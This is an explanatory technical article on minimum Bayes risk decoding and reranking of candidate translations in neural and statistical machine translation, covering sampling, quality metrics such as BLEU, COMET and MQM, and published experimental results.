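# Minimum Bayes risk decoding and candidate reranking in machine translation, and training on a model's own alternatives

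## What does a translation system produce, and how is its quality measured?

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one human language into another. A system can produce many translations of the same sentence, but the user usually sees only one. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding and candidate reranking are two ways to choose it. In both, the system first generates a list of complete translations, called candidates, and then uses a measure of translation quality to choose which one to output. MBR decoding chooses the candidate that is most similar, on average, to the other likely translations. Reranking scores each candidate separately and chooses the one with the highest score. Shankar Kumar and William Byrne brought MBR decoding to machine translation in 2004 for statistical systems, and researchers returned to it around 2020 for neural ones. Related methods train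 the system on the scored candidates.

### A probability for every possible output

A neural translation model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of, typically, some 32,000 entries. Given the source sentence x and the tokens written so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next, including a special token that ends the sentence. The probability of a complete translation y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

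log P(y | x) = Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁, x)

Every string of tokens receives some probability, however absurd it is as a translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) points out that a vocabulary of 32,000 allows more translations of 20 words or fewer than there are atoms in the observable universe. This distribution is too large to write out in full, so we can only search it or sample from it.

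Developers train the model by maximum likelihood. They collect source sentences with human translations, called references, and adjust the network's parameters to raise the total log-probability of the references. At each position, this makes the reference's next token more probable given the reference's previous tokens, and the alternatives become less probable because the probabilities must sum to one. The objective treats an excellent paraphrase and a serious mistranslation the same way, because neither is the reference.

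### Getting candidates by search

The standard way to translate with such a model is to look for the most probable output, which is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. Exact search is too slow for practical use, so systems approximate it with beam search. Beam search starts from an empty translation, extends it by every token in the vocabulary, and keeps the n extensions with the highest total log-probability. It then extends each of those and again keeps the best n. Translations that have reached the end token are not extended further, but they can still be among the best n. The search stops when the best of the n translations is finished. The beam size, n, is commonly 4 or 5, and many systems add a correction for length because each extra token lowers the total log-probability.

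Search can also return an n-best list, which contains the n best translations it found instead of only the top one. Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues note in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) that candidates from beam search are typically close variants of one another. This limits how much choosing among them later can improve the translation.

### Getting candidates by sampling

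Ancestral sampling draws the first token at random according to the model's probabilities, then the second given the first, and so on until it draws the end token. A translation with probability 0.01 appears about once in a hundred draws, so a large set of samples represents the whole distribution fairly well.

For most sentences, a translation model spreads its probability over so many translations that even the most probable one is usually improbable. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) drew 1,000 samples for each test sentence from models that translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. On news text, the distinct translations among the samples covered on average 7 to 9% of the German models' probability. For the other two languages, where training data were scarce, the figure was under 1%. The beam search output was missing from the samples for more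 than half of the German test sentences.

Individual samples are also erratic. On English–German news, a single random sample averaged 20.5 on METEOR, a measure of word overlap with a reference, against 34.9 for beam search. Much of the problem comes from the tail of the distribution, the many tokens that each have a very low probability. *Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes, 2023) shows one step of an English–German translation at which only five tokens have a probability of 0.02 or more. The thousands of others have a combined probability of 21.4%. If every step of a 20-token sentence had a tail like that, fewer than one sample in a hundred would contain no tokens from the tail.

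Several adjustments deal with this. Temperature (τ) raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. With three tokens at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens the distribution to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while a temperature of 2 flattens it to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, say 0.9. At an uncertain step that set can still contain hundreds of tokens, and Freitag and colleagues show a case with almost 400. Epsilon sampling discards every token whose probability falls below a threshold ε, which they set to 0.02. At the step described above, it would leave five tokens to draw from. The number of tokens kept varies with the model's uncertainty, but very improbable tokens are always excluded.

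### Scoring a translation

BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it computes the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference, p₁ to p₄, and takes their geometric mean. Precision of this kind favours short outputs, so BLEU multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty BP:

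BLEU = BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^¼, with BP = 1 if the translation is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise,

where c is the length of the translation and r that of the reference. A translation half as long as its reference keeps about 37% of its score.

A German sentence used as an example by Freitag and colleagues shows how crude BLEU is. The reference translation is "A security service monitors the curfew." One system wrote "A security guard supervises the curfew." Counting the full stop as a word, the system's output matches the reference on five of seven words, three of six two-word sequences, one of five three-word sequences and none of the four four-word sequences. The geometric mean of these fractions is zero, even though most readers would accept the translation. BLEU is usually computed over a whole test set, where the counts are added together and a missing match in one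 sentence matters less. It is less suited to choosing among candidates for a single sentence.

Learned metrics replace the counting with a neural network. Developers train the network to predict the ratings that people gave past translations. Many of those ratings are direct assessments, in which a rater gives the translation a single overall score. Some learned metrics compare the candidate with a reference, while others do quality estimation (QE), scoring the candidate against the source sentence alone.

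| Measure | Inputs besides the candidate | Human information behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | reference | the reference translation only |
| BLEURT | reference | the reference, plus human ratings of other translations |
| COMET | source and reference | the reference, plus human ratings of other translations |
| COMET-QE, CometKiwi | source | human ratings of other translations |
| MetricX-QE | source | human ratings of other translations |
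| MQM | source, with the surrounding document | a professional translator's judgement of this very translation |

The last column matters because a method that picks or trains on candidates with COMET or CometKiwi may involve no human rater and still draw on thousands of human judgements through the metric. The metrics also share many of these judgements. *MBR and QE Finetuning* (Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues, 2023) reports that BLEURT and the 2020 version of COMET learned from the same human ratings. It describes MetricX-QE as having the same architecture and human ratings as its reference-based counterpart, MetricX, but taking the source sentence as input instead of the reference. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that most current metrics have similar training data and architectures. Because of this overlap, agreement between two metrics is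 weaker evidence than it looks.

The networks behind these metrics have grown. MetricX-25, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025), is a finetuned version of Google's open-weight language model Gemma 3. A general language model can also be prompted to judge translations. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) obtains scores, error annotations and corrections in one pass from open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. In the 2025 evaluation at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, large language models did well at ranking whole systems, but *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that reference-based metrics beat them on individual segments, which are usually single sentences. Reranking depends on accuracy at this segment level.

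### MQM

Researchers test whether these scores can be trusted by comparing them with human judgments. The most careful protocol in regular use is MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). Professional translators read each sentence in its document, mark every error, and give it a category and a severity. In the version that Google's researchers use, a major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1 point, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment's score is the average over its annotators, and lower is better. For the German sentence about the curfew, another system wrote "A security guard keeps watch over the premises." The annotators marked "premises" as a major error, which adds 5 points.

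*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) applied MQM to more than 100,000 segments of human and machine translation and found that crowd workers' ratings correlated poorly with the MQM ratings. This is a problem for learned metrics, because many of the direct assessments they were trained on came from crowd workers. MQM ratings are also noisy. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of annotators of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, which is still clearly better than the agreement under simpler protocols.

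Reference translations also vary in how they are produced. WMT (2026) warns participants in its latest evaluation task that any references will be machine output that people have corrected or that an automatic process has selected and reviewed.

### Where probability and quality part

Translation models are trained to maximize likelihood, but the most probable translation can be a bad one. Stahlberg and Byrne showed this by comparing beam search with exact search, which always finds the most probable translation. Exact search is feasible for analysis because every added token lowers the log-probability, so the search can abandon any partial translation that already scores below the best complete one. It is still far too slow for practical use. On 2,169 English–German sentences, beam search of size 10 missed the most probable translation 57.7% of the time but scored 30.3 BLEU, while exact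 search scored 2.1. The most probable output was the empty translation for 51.8% of the sentences.

Much of this happens because a translation's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks as tokens are added. A 25-token translation in which every token has probability 0.8 has a total probability of about 0.004. The empty translation consists only of the end token, so it is more probable if the model gives that token more than 0.004 at the first step. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the empty translation was almost always the most probable. Length normalisation removes the empty outputs, but exact search still scored only 36.4 BLEU, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search, on the part of the test set where the comparison was feasible.

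Researchers disagree over what is at fault. Stahlberg and Byrne blame the model, while Eikema and Aziz blame the decision to output its most probable translation. When the empty translation appeared among Eikema and Aziz's 1,000 samples, it appeared only about once, so it can be the most probable output and still be rare. They also found that the samples matched human translations in length and word use better than beam search did. When they used the reference translation to pick the best of 30 samples for each English–German sentence, the METEOR score was 35.7, just above beam search. The distribution therefore contains good translations, which is a reason to choose differently among the model's outputs. It also contains many bad ones, as the average of 20.5 shows, which is a reason to change the model.

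Human ratings also show that a more probable translation isn't always a better one. Freitag and colleagues compared beam search with MBR decoding over 1,024 samples, trying several sampling methods and measuring agreement with BLEURT. Professional translators then scored the results with MQM, where lower is better. In all four language directions, beam search gave the most probable translations and the worst-rated ones. For English–German, its translations had an average log-probability of −5.4 under the model and an MQM score of 1.36. MBR decoding with epsilon sampling had −10.8 and 1.04, and a human translation had −30.6 and 0.55. Beam search had a higher BLEU score than every MBR variant, even though the translators rated its translations worse.

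Probability tracks quality over part of its range, but not near the top, where beam search operates. Improbable translations are not necessarily good, either. Raising the temperature of epsilon sampling to 2 lowered the log-probability to −20.5 and worsened the MQM score to 1.26.

Finkelstein and colleagues call this the "model-perplexity-versus-quality mismatch", where perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. The mismatch persists in large language models. In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) found that, for a strong translation model with 7 billion parameters, beam search did worse than drawing ten samples and keeping the one CometKiwi rated highest. They compared the two methods using COMET, a metric closely related to CometKiwi, so the size of the gap should be treated with some caution.

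### Five questions to ask of any method

The methods that try to close this gap have more in common than their many names suggest, and five questions distinguish them.

1. Where do the candidates come from? They may come from search or from sampling, and from the model itself or from a stronger one.
2. What scores them? It may be a metric with a human reference, the same metric with other candidates standing in for the reference, a QE metric, or a person.
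3. Does the score select, weight or contrast? A method can keep the best candidate and discard the rest, let every candidate count according to its score, or set a better candidate against a worse one.
4. Which parameters change? The answer ranges from none, through a handful of weights that combine several scores, to the entire network.
5. Does the method draw new candidates as the model changes? A list drawn once, before training, describes a model that training then leaves behind.

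In plain beam search, the candidates come from the model's own search, and the system selects one by the probability the model assigns it. No parameters change, and the fifth question does not apply.

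## How does minimum Bayes risk decoding choose among candidates?

MBR decoding looks for the translation with the highest expected quality, averaged over the translations that are likely under the model, whereas beam search looks for the most probable translation. The rule comes from statistical decision theory, which studies how to choose an action when its consequences are uncertain. Here the action is to output a particular sentence, and the uncertainty is about what a competent human translator would have written, since most sentences have many acceptable translations.

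### Deriving the rule

Suppose that the system outputs h and that a human translator would have written r. A loss function L(h, r) measures how bad the mismatch is. It could be 1 − BLEU, for example. We don't know r, but if we knew how often human translators would write each possible r for the source sentence x, we could compute the expected loss of h, which statisticians call the Bayes risk:

Risk(h) = Σᵣ P_human(r | x) × L(h, r)

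The best output is the one with the lowest risk. It is usually easier to look for the highest expected utility instead, where the utility u(h, r) is the negative of the loss. Adding a constant to the loss, like the 1 in 1 − BLEU, does not change which output is best.

We cannot compute this sum as it stands. Nobody knows P_human, so MBR decoding uses the translation model's distribution in its place. The sum also covers every possible string of words, so MBR decoding replaces it with a sum over a list of translations generated by the model. These act as pseudo-references. The output, too, has to come from a list. The rule becomes:

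choose the h in H that maximises Σᵣ w(r) × u(h, r), summed over all r in S

H is the candidate list, S is the list of pseudo-references, and w(r) is the weight of pseudo-reference r. Most experiments use the same list for H and S. If S is an n-best list, each translation appears once, and w(r) is its probability under the model, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. If S consists of M random samples, each sample has weight 1/M. Duplicates should stay in the sample, because they account for more probable translations being drawn more often.

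MAP decoding is the special case in which the utility is 1 if h and r are identical and 0 otherwise, which corresponds to 0/1 loss. The only nonzero term in the sum is then the one where r equals h, so the expected utility of h is its probability. Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, use this to explain what is wrong with MAP decoding: it is optimal only under a loss that penalises a good paraphrase as heavily as a bad translation. With random samples, 0/1 loss picks the most frequent sample, as in a majority vote.

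In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) list three ways these substitutions can fail. The model's distribution may be too far from that of human translators. The metric may be unreliable when it compares a candidate with a poor pseudo-reference, since its developers designed it for comparisons with good human translations. The metric may also give a bad translation a high score even when it uses real references. Researchers can check for the first two problems with a metric and some human references, but the third requires human raters.

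### A worked example

Suppose a model gives three candidates, A, B and C, the probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. B and C are similar, with a utility of 0.8 between them, and A is unlike both, with a utility of 0.2 between it and each of them.

| Candidate | Probability | Utility against A | Utility against B | Utility against C | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
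| B | 0.35 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.61 |

The expected utility of B, for instance, is 0.40 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.63. MAP decoding picks A, and MBR decoding picks B. This could arise if the source sentence is ambiguous, A expresses one reading, and B and C are two wordings of the other. The second reading would have a total probability of 0.60, but split between B (0.35) and C (0.25), so neither would be more probable than A (0.40).

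The result depends on the utility. If B and C had a utility below 0.36 against each other, A would win under MBR decoding as well. A metric that does not recognise paraphrases therefore makes MBR decoding behave more like MAP decoding. The result also depends on the model. If the first reading is right, B is a worse translation than A, but there would be no way to tell from the calculation.

Sampling adds some noise. A appears 12 times on average in a set of 30 random samples, but in about 18% of such sets it makes up at least half of the samples and wins. With 1,000 samples this almost never happens.

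### From speech recognition to translation

Vaibhava Goel and William Byrne applied MBR decoding to speech recognition in 2000. Kumar and Byrne then applied it to translation, aiming to tune an existing system to whichever measure its users cared about without retraining it. They used a statistical system to produce the 1,000 most probable English translations of each sentence in a set of Chinese news stories, and reordered each list under four loss functions. They evaluated the results against four reference translations of each sentence.

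Three of the losses compare only the words. One is 1 − BLEU. Word error rate counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the reference. Position-independent error rate does the same but ignores word order. The fourth loss compares syntax. A parser analyses the Chinese sentence and both English ones, and word alignments link each part of the Chinese tree to a part of each English tree. The loss is the number of places where the two English parts differ. Kumar and Byrne give an example of two outputs that score the same on all three word-based measures. One contains "Guangdong exported high-tech products" and the other "Guangdong's high-tech products", which is only a noun phrase. Their syntactic error rates are 65.4% and 92.3% respectively.

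| Decoder | BLEU (higher is better) | Word error rate | Position-independent error rate | Syntactic error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 31.2 | 64.9 | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| MBR, BLEU loss | 31.5 | 65.1 | 41.1 | 68.9 |
| MBR, word error rate | 31.3 | 64.3 | 40.8 | 68.5 |
| MBR, position-independent error rate | 31.3 | 64.6 | 40.4 | 68.6 |
| MBR, syntactic loss | 30.7 | 64.1 | 41.1 | 68.0 |
| 70% confidence interval | ±0.3 | ±0.9 | ±0.6 | ±1.0 |

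Choosing by each loss improved the corresponding measure, but the gains are small. The improvement of 0.3 BLEU only equals its 70% confidence interval, which is much more lenient than the usual 95% interval. The improvement in word error rate, from 64.9 to 64.3, is within its interval. Only the gain in position-independent error rate is clearly larger than its interval. Choosing by the syntactic loss lowered BLEU to 30.7, so improving one measure can worsen another. Kumar and Byrne did not ask people to rate the translations, and they note that they had not yet checked whether the syntactic loss agrees with human judgement.

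### Lattices and forests

A statistical system considers far more translations than a list of 1,000 can hold. It can store many more of them in a lattice, a graph in which each path from start to finish is one translation. Tromble, Kumar and colleagues (2008), in *Lattice Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, used lattices that held about 10⁸¹ translations of an average Arabic sentence. That is too many to compare in pairs, so they replaced BLEU with an approximation that adds up a separate contribution from each short word sequence. A candidate's expected utility then depends only on how probable each of its word sequences is across the whole lattice, and a program can compute those probabilities once per sentence.

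For Arabic to English, MAP decoding scored 43.7 BLEU, MBR decoding over 1,000-best lists scored 43.9, and lattice MBR scored 44.9. For English to Chinese, the scores were 41.4, 42.0 and 42.6, respectively. For Chinese to English, lattice MBR had no statistically significant advantage over list MBR.

A lattice provides more candidates and more pseudo-references than a 1,000-best list. To find out which matters, Tromble and colleagues restricted each to the list in turn. The Arabic–English score stayed at 44.6 when they restricted the candidates, but fell to 44.1 when they restricted the pseudo-references. The gain therefore came mostly from the extra pseudo-references, which gave a better estimate of the expected utility. They also had to flatten the model's probabilities, because tuning had given the top translation such a high probability that MBR decoding would otherwise rarely have chosen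 another.

Systems that translate with grammar rules produce forests, which are like lattices but also record how phrases nest. DeNero, Chiang and Knight (2009), in *Fast Consensus Decoding over Translation Forests*, extended the approach to these and found a shortcut that also works on ordinary lists. Instead of comparing a candidate with every pseudo-reference, they compare it once with an average pseudo-reference, described by its expected word counts. One of their examples has three candidates:

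- "efficient forest decoding", with probability 0.3
- "efficient for rusty coating", with probability 0.3
- "A fish ain't forest decoding", with probability 0.4

The expected count of "efficient" is 0.6, and "forest" and "decoding" each have 0.7. If the utility is the share of a candidate's words that occur in the reference, the first candidate scores (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.667. The others score 0.375 and 0.520, so the method chooses the first candidate, although the third is the most probable. For a simple utility like this one, the shortcut gives the same result as comparing all the pairs. For BLEU it gives a slightly different rule, which improved translations about as much as the pairwise comparison and ran 80 times faster on 1,000-best lists. Using whole forests improved scores by up to 1.0 BLEU.

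### Return with neural models

Beam search became the standard again when neural systems replaced statistical ones. A few researchers tried MBR decoding with neural models, but they took their pseudo-references from beam search and reported needing very large beams. Eikema and Aziz argued that this repeats the original mistake, because beam search collects translations from the top of the distribution, which is not representative of the rest. Eikema and Aziz used random samples instead.

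Their argument depends on how thinly a neural model spreads its probability across translations. When they drew 1,000 samples per sentence, all 1,000 were different for 46.7% of the English–German news sentences and 87.3% of the sentences translated from Sinhala to English. Each translation in such a sample occurs only once, so frequency can't distinguish between them. Expected utility still can, because some samples resemble many others and some resemble none. An empty translation that appears once is as frequent as any other, but it shares nothing with them, so its expected utility is close to zero.

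The first results were mixed. Eikema and Aziz drew 30 samples per sentence and used METEOR, a word-overlap measure, as the utility. On English–German news, MBR decoding scored 31.5 METEOR against 34.9 for beam search. It beat beam search for translation into Nepali (34.9 against 31.3) and Sinhala (34.8 against 30.3), but did slightly worse from those languages into English. The results were also scored with METEOR, which should have favoured MBR decoding. The German samples did contain good translations, because using the reference translation to choose from sets of the same size had slightly beaten beam search. MBR decoding may have missed them because the sample was small, and Eikema and Aziz suggest that more samples might close the gap.

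In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller and Sennrich (2021) asked which known faults of neural translation disappear when MBR decoding replaces beam search. They used up to 100 samples and several versions of BLEU, METEOR and chrF, a metric that counts shared character sequences.

MBR decoding did not eliminate length errors in Müller and Sennrich's German–French test. The references averaged 20.2 tokens and the beam search output 19.6. MBR decoding with BLEU also averaged 19.6, because BLEU for single sentences favours short outputs. The average was 20.9 with a version of chrF that rewards covering the whole reference, and 18.0 with one that penalises superfluous text. Müller and Sennrich tried to cancel the bias by scoring each pair of translations twice, with each translation serving once as the reference, and averaging the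 two scores, but the outputs were still too short. MBR decoding also overuses common words, though less than beam search does. A rare word appears in few of the samples, so a candidate that contains it matches few pseudo-references.

MBR decoding was much better than beam search at avoiding completely wrong outputs. Müller and Sennrich added untranslated sentences to the training data, so that the model sometimes learned to copy its input. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, beam search copied the source in around half of its outputs and MBR decoding in fewer than 10%. They also trained a system on medical texts and tested it on other kinds of text, where such systems often produce fluent sentences that have nothing to do with the source. MBR decoding produced fewer of these, and it beat beam search in two of the four unfamiliar domains. On text like the training data, it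 came close to beam search but did not beat it.

These results fit the A/B/C example. MBR decoding rejects a bad candidate that is unlike the others, but it cannot correct a bias built into the utility. Its protection against copies of the source is also limited, because identical copies raise each other's scores. If copies became common enough in the sample, one of them would be chosen.

### Learned metrics as the utility

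Freitag and colleagues were the first to use neural metrics as utilities for MBR decoding. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models that translate between English and German, and tested five utilities. BLEU and chrF measure surface overlap. YiSi compares words by their representations in a neural language model, so it can match synonyms, but it is not trained on human ratings. The other two were versions of BLEURT, which is trained on such ratings. Professional translators then scored the outputs with MQM, where lower scores are better.

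| Output | BLEU, English–German | Log-probability, English–German | MQM, English–German | MQM, German–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | −11.5 | 2.030 | 0.345 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | −11.2 | 1.855 | 0.323 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | −13.2 | 2.139 | 0.380 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | −11.4 | 2.445 | 0.307 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | −18.7 | 1.571 | 0.302 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | −24.4 | 1.661 | 0.272 |
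| Human translation | 31.5 | −38.0 | 0.388 | 0.447 |

For English to German, minimum Bayes risk decoding with either version of BLEURT produced significantly better translations than beam search. The translators marked 98 major terminology errors and 7 major omissions with BLEURT v0.2, compared with 151 and 18 with beam search. BLEURT also did better for German to English, but the differences were small and the scores were already very good. The human translation ranked last for German to English because it contained critical errors, which shows that a single reference can be unreliable.

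With overlap metrics, minimum Bayes risk decoding mostly chose translations close to those of beam search. A candidate can match many pseudo-references word for word only if it uses the most common wording, which is also what beam search finds. BLEURT gives credit to paraphrases, so decoding with it could choose translations that are much less probable under the model. With BLEURT v0.2, BLEU fell by almost nine points, which conflicted with the translators' ratings, as in the experiment with epsilon sampling.

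A large set of pseudo-references can be a better guide for choosing a translation than one human reference. The English–German test set has two human translations of every sentence. Freitag and colleagues used one to select the best of the 1,000 samples and the other to score the choice, which gave a BLEURT score of 0.774 or 0.779, depending on which reference they used for selection. MBR decoding, which used no human reference, scored 0.789 and 0.790 in the same two comparisons. One translator's word choices are partly accidental, and averaging over many pseudo-references removes some of their effect. Because the researchers used BLEURT both to select and to score the translations, the comparison shows that the pseudo-references estimate BLEURT well, but it is weaker evidence of quality as readers see it.

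The method also needs a good model. Freitag and colleagues repeated the English–German experiment with a model a quarter of the size, and had professional translators rate the outputs from 0 to 6. With the large model, MBR decoding raised the average rating from 4.47 to 4.67. With the small one, it lowered the rating from 4.31 to 3.55, although the BLEURT score rose slightly. This mismatch between metric scores and human ratings is the third danger listed above.

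The small model's samples lowered quality more as candidates than as pseudo-references. MBR decoding scored 79.0 BLEURT with the large model's samples in both roles. The score fell to 76.2 when only the pseudo-references came from the small model, and to 73.0 when only the candidates did. Tromble and colleagues had found the reverse with lattices, where the pseudo-references mattered more. A likely reason is that an n-best list represents only a narrow and one-sided part of the distribution, while even a few random samples represent it fairly.

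### Comparing in both directions

Many utilities depend on which translation takes the role of the reference. BLEU, for example, counts how much of the candidate occurs in the reference, and swapping the two changes the score. Standard MBR decoding only uses one direction. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, bring in the other. They start from the table of utilities between all candidates and all pseudo-references, and divide each entry by the total so that the table looks like a joint probability distribution over pairs. From this they derive four terms and give each an adjustable weight:

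score(h) = Σᵣ P(r | h)^α × P(h)^β × P(h | r)^γ × P(r)^δ

These probabilities are calculated from the utilities, not taken from the translation model. P(h | r) is the share of pseudo-reference r's total utility that comes from candidate h, and P(r | h) is the same with the roles swapped. P(r) is large when the pseudo-reference resembles many of the candidates, and P(h) is a similar weight for the candidate.

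Standard MBR decoding corresponds to weights of 0, 0, 1 and 1, since P(h | r) × P(r) is the rescaled utility. When all four weights are zero, the utility no longer affects the choice, and Sakai and colleagues equate this case with MAP decoding. They tried nine values for each weight on twelve combinations of test set and language direction, with 256 samples from a multilingual translation model. The best settings depended much more on the metric than on the languages. With BLEU as the utility, raising δ helped and raising α hurt. With BERTScore, which matches words by their neural representations, raising either helped.

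So far this has been more useful as an explanation than as a way to improve translations. Sakai and colleagues picked the best weights on the 2022 English–German test set and applied them to the 2023 set, where the chrF score rose from 50.05 to 50.18. They report no human evaluation. But the extra calculation takes little compute because it is simple arithmetic on the table of utilities.

### The cost of comparing every pair

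Filling in that table takes a lot of computation, because MBR decoding with N candidates that also serve as pseudo-references needs N × N utility scores. Freitag and colleagues needed a million BLEURT scores for each source sentence, which they describe as impractical at scale. Scoring each candidate on its own with a QE metric would take only N scores.

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer pseudo-references. Freitag and colleagues compared 1,000 candidates with only five pseudo-references, which takes 5,000 scores, and still found large improvements over beam search as measured by BLEURT. Keeping a random subset of the translations worked better than keeping the most probable ones. When they shortened the candidate and pseudo-reference lists together, 8 samples were enough to beat beam search for English to German and 13 for German to English.

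The number of pseudo-references needed depends on the utility. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, scored 256 English–German candidates against 4, 32 or 256 pseudo-references. With COMET as the utility, four pseudo-references raised the COMET score by 7.2 points over the output without MBR decoding, and 256 raised it by 8.0. These gains are overstated because COMET was also used to choose the translations, but CometKiwi, which was not, rose by 4.3 and 4.9 points. With BLEU as the utility, four pseudo-references lowered the BLEU score by 1.7 points, and 256 raised it by 0.9. BLEU measures word overlap, so it needs many pseudo-references to cover the different ways of saying the same thing, while COMET can match a paraphrase using only a few.

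Other methods keep the full lists but avoid computing most of the scores. Julius Cheng and Andreas Vlachos (2023) start with a few pseudo-references, drop the candidates that are unlikely to win, and add more pseudo-references for those that remain. Firas Trabelsi and colleagues (2024) compute only part of the table, such as one eighth, and estimate the rest. This works because two candidates that score alike against some pseudo-references tend to score alike against the others. Jannis Vamvas and Rico Sennrich (2024) combine the pseudo-references into one before comparing, as DeNero and colleagues had done with word counts.

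These savings matter less when the translator is a large language model. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Quit While You're Ahead*, measured the time per sentence with three such models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Generating 512 candidates took 53.52 seconds on average, and comparing all the pairs with COMET took 1.40 seconds. Cheng and Vlachos's method cut the comparison to 0.33 seconds and Trabelsi and colleagues' to 0.53, but neither sped up the whole process by more than a factor of 1.05. COMET also needs unusually little computation for a utility, because it can encode each sentence once and reuse the result, whereas BLEURT has to process every pair together.

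Chen and colleagues propose QUIT, which saves time on generation instead. The system generates eight candidates at a time and recomputes the best expected utility after each batch. In the main setting, it checks these values in blocks of eight batches and stops generating if they varied by no more than 0.001 within a block. This made MBR decoding 1.47 to 2.66 times faster on test sets covering 19 language pairs, and most automatic scores stayed statistically equivalent to those with all 512 candidates. The best expected utility can take a long time to settle because every new sample is also a new pseudo-reference, which changes the expected utility of earlier candidates.

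## How does reranking differ from choosing by consensus?

In MBR decoding, adding a candidate to the list can change the scores of all the others. Reranking scores each candidate separately, so a new candidate may score highest but can't change the other scores. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Listwise Ranking Functions for Statistical Machine Translation*, call the first kind of score listwise and the second pointwise. A pointwise score has to come from something other than agreement among the candidates, such as a trained ranker or a QE metric.

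### Training a reranker

Before reliable learned metrics existed, researchers trained a reranker for each translation system. Shen, Sarkar and Och (2004), in *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation*, did this for a statistical system that translated Chinese into English. The system produced its 1,000 best translations for each of 993 development sentences. The researchers described every translation by a set of numbers, called features, and the reranker's score was a weighted sum of them:

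score(y) = w₁ f₁(x, y) + w₂ f₂(x, y) + … + wₖ fₖ(x, y)

Six features came from the system itself, and a summer workshop in 2003 had produced more than 450 others. Some were simple, such as whether parentheses and quotation marks match. The most useful was the score from IBM Model 1, an early translation model that ignores word order. It gives a translation a low score if nothing in the English accounts for one of the Chinese words. Och, Gildea and colleagues found in *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation* that this feature alone raised BLEU from 31.6 to 32.5. They credit it with correcting the system's tendency to drop content words.

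Learning the weights requires examples of good and bad candidates. There were almost a million translations, too many to rank by hand, so Shen and colleagues scored each one against the human references with an automatic metric and ranked the candidates by that score. Their first training method treats the top part of each ranked list as good and the bottom part as bad, and ignores the middle. It is a variant of the perceptron, a simple algorithm that changes its weights only when it makes a mistake. Whenever the weights fail to score a good candidate above a bad one by a set margin, the algorithm adds the difference between their features to the weights.

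The method doesn't try to separate the single best candidate from the rest because the best one is hard to identify. With several reference translations, two candidates may each be close to a different reference. A second method, ordinal regression, uses more of the ranking. It compares only pairs of candidates that are at least 20 places apart and in which one's rank number is at most half the other's. It also requires larger margins near the top of the list, since only the top candidate will be output.

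Shen and colleagues compared both with minimum error rate training, an existing way to set the weights. These are the BLEU scores on 878 test sentences:

| Training method | Six original features | Four features added | Larger combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum error rate training | 31.6 | 32.6 | 32.9 |
| Perceptron, good against bad | 31.7 | 32.8 | 32.6 |
| Perceptron, ordinal regression | 31.4 | 32.7 | 32.9 |

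Reranking raised the BLEU score by about one point, and the choice of training method made no significant difference. Adding more features did not always help. When the researchers added 50 features, most of them uninformative on their own, the first perceptron converged very slowly and the second had not converged after 10,000 iterations.

### Reranking with a QE metric

A QE metric can be used as a ready-made reranker, and it needs far fewer scores than MBR decoding because it doesn't compare candidates in pairs. Many sentences also don't need a long candidate list. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) drew 1,024 candidates per sentence. With a 2-billion-parameter translation model, about 60% of sentences had reached at least 95% of their possible gain by the 128th candidate, while others kept improving.

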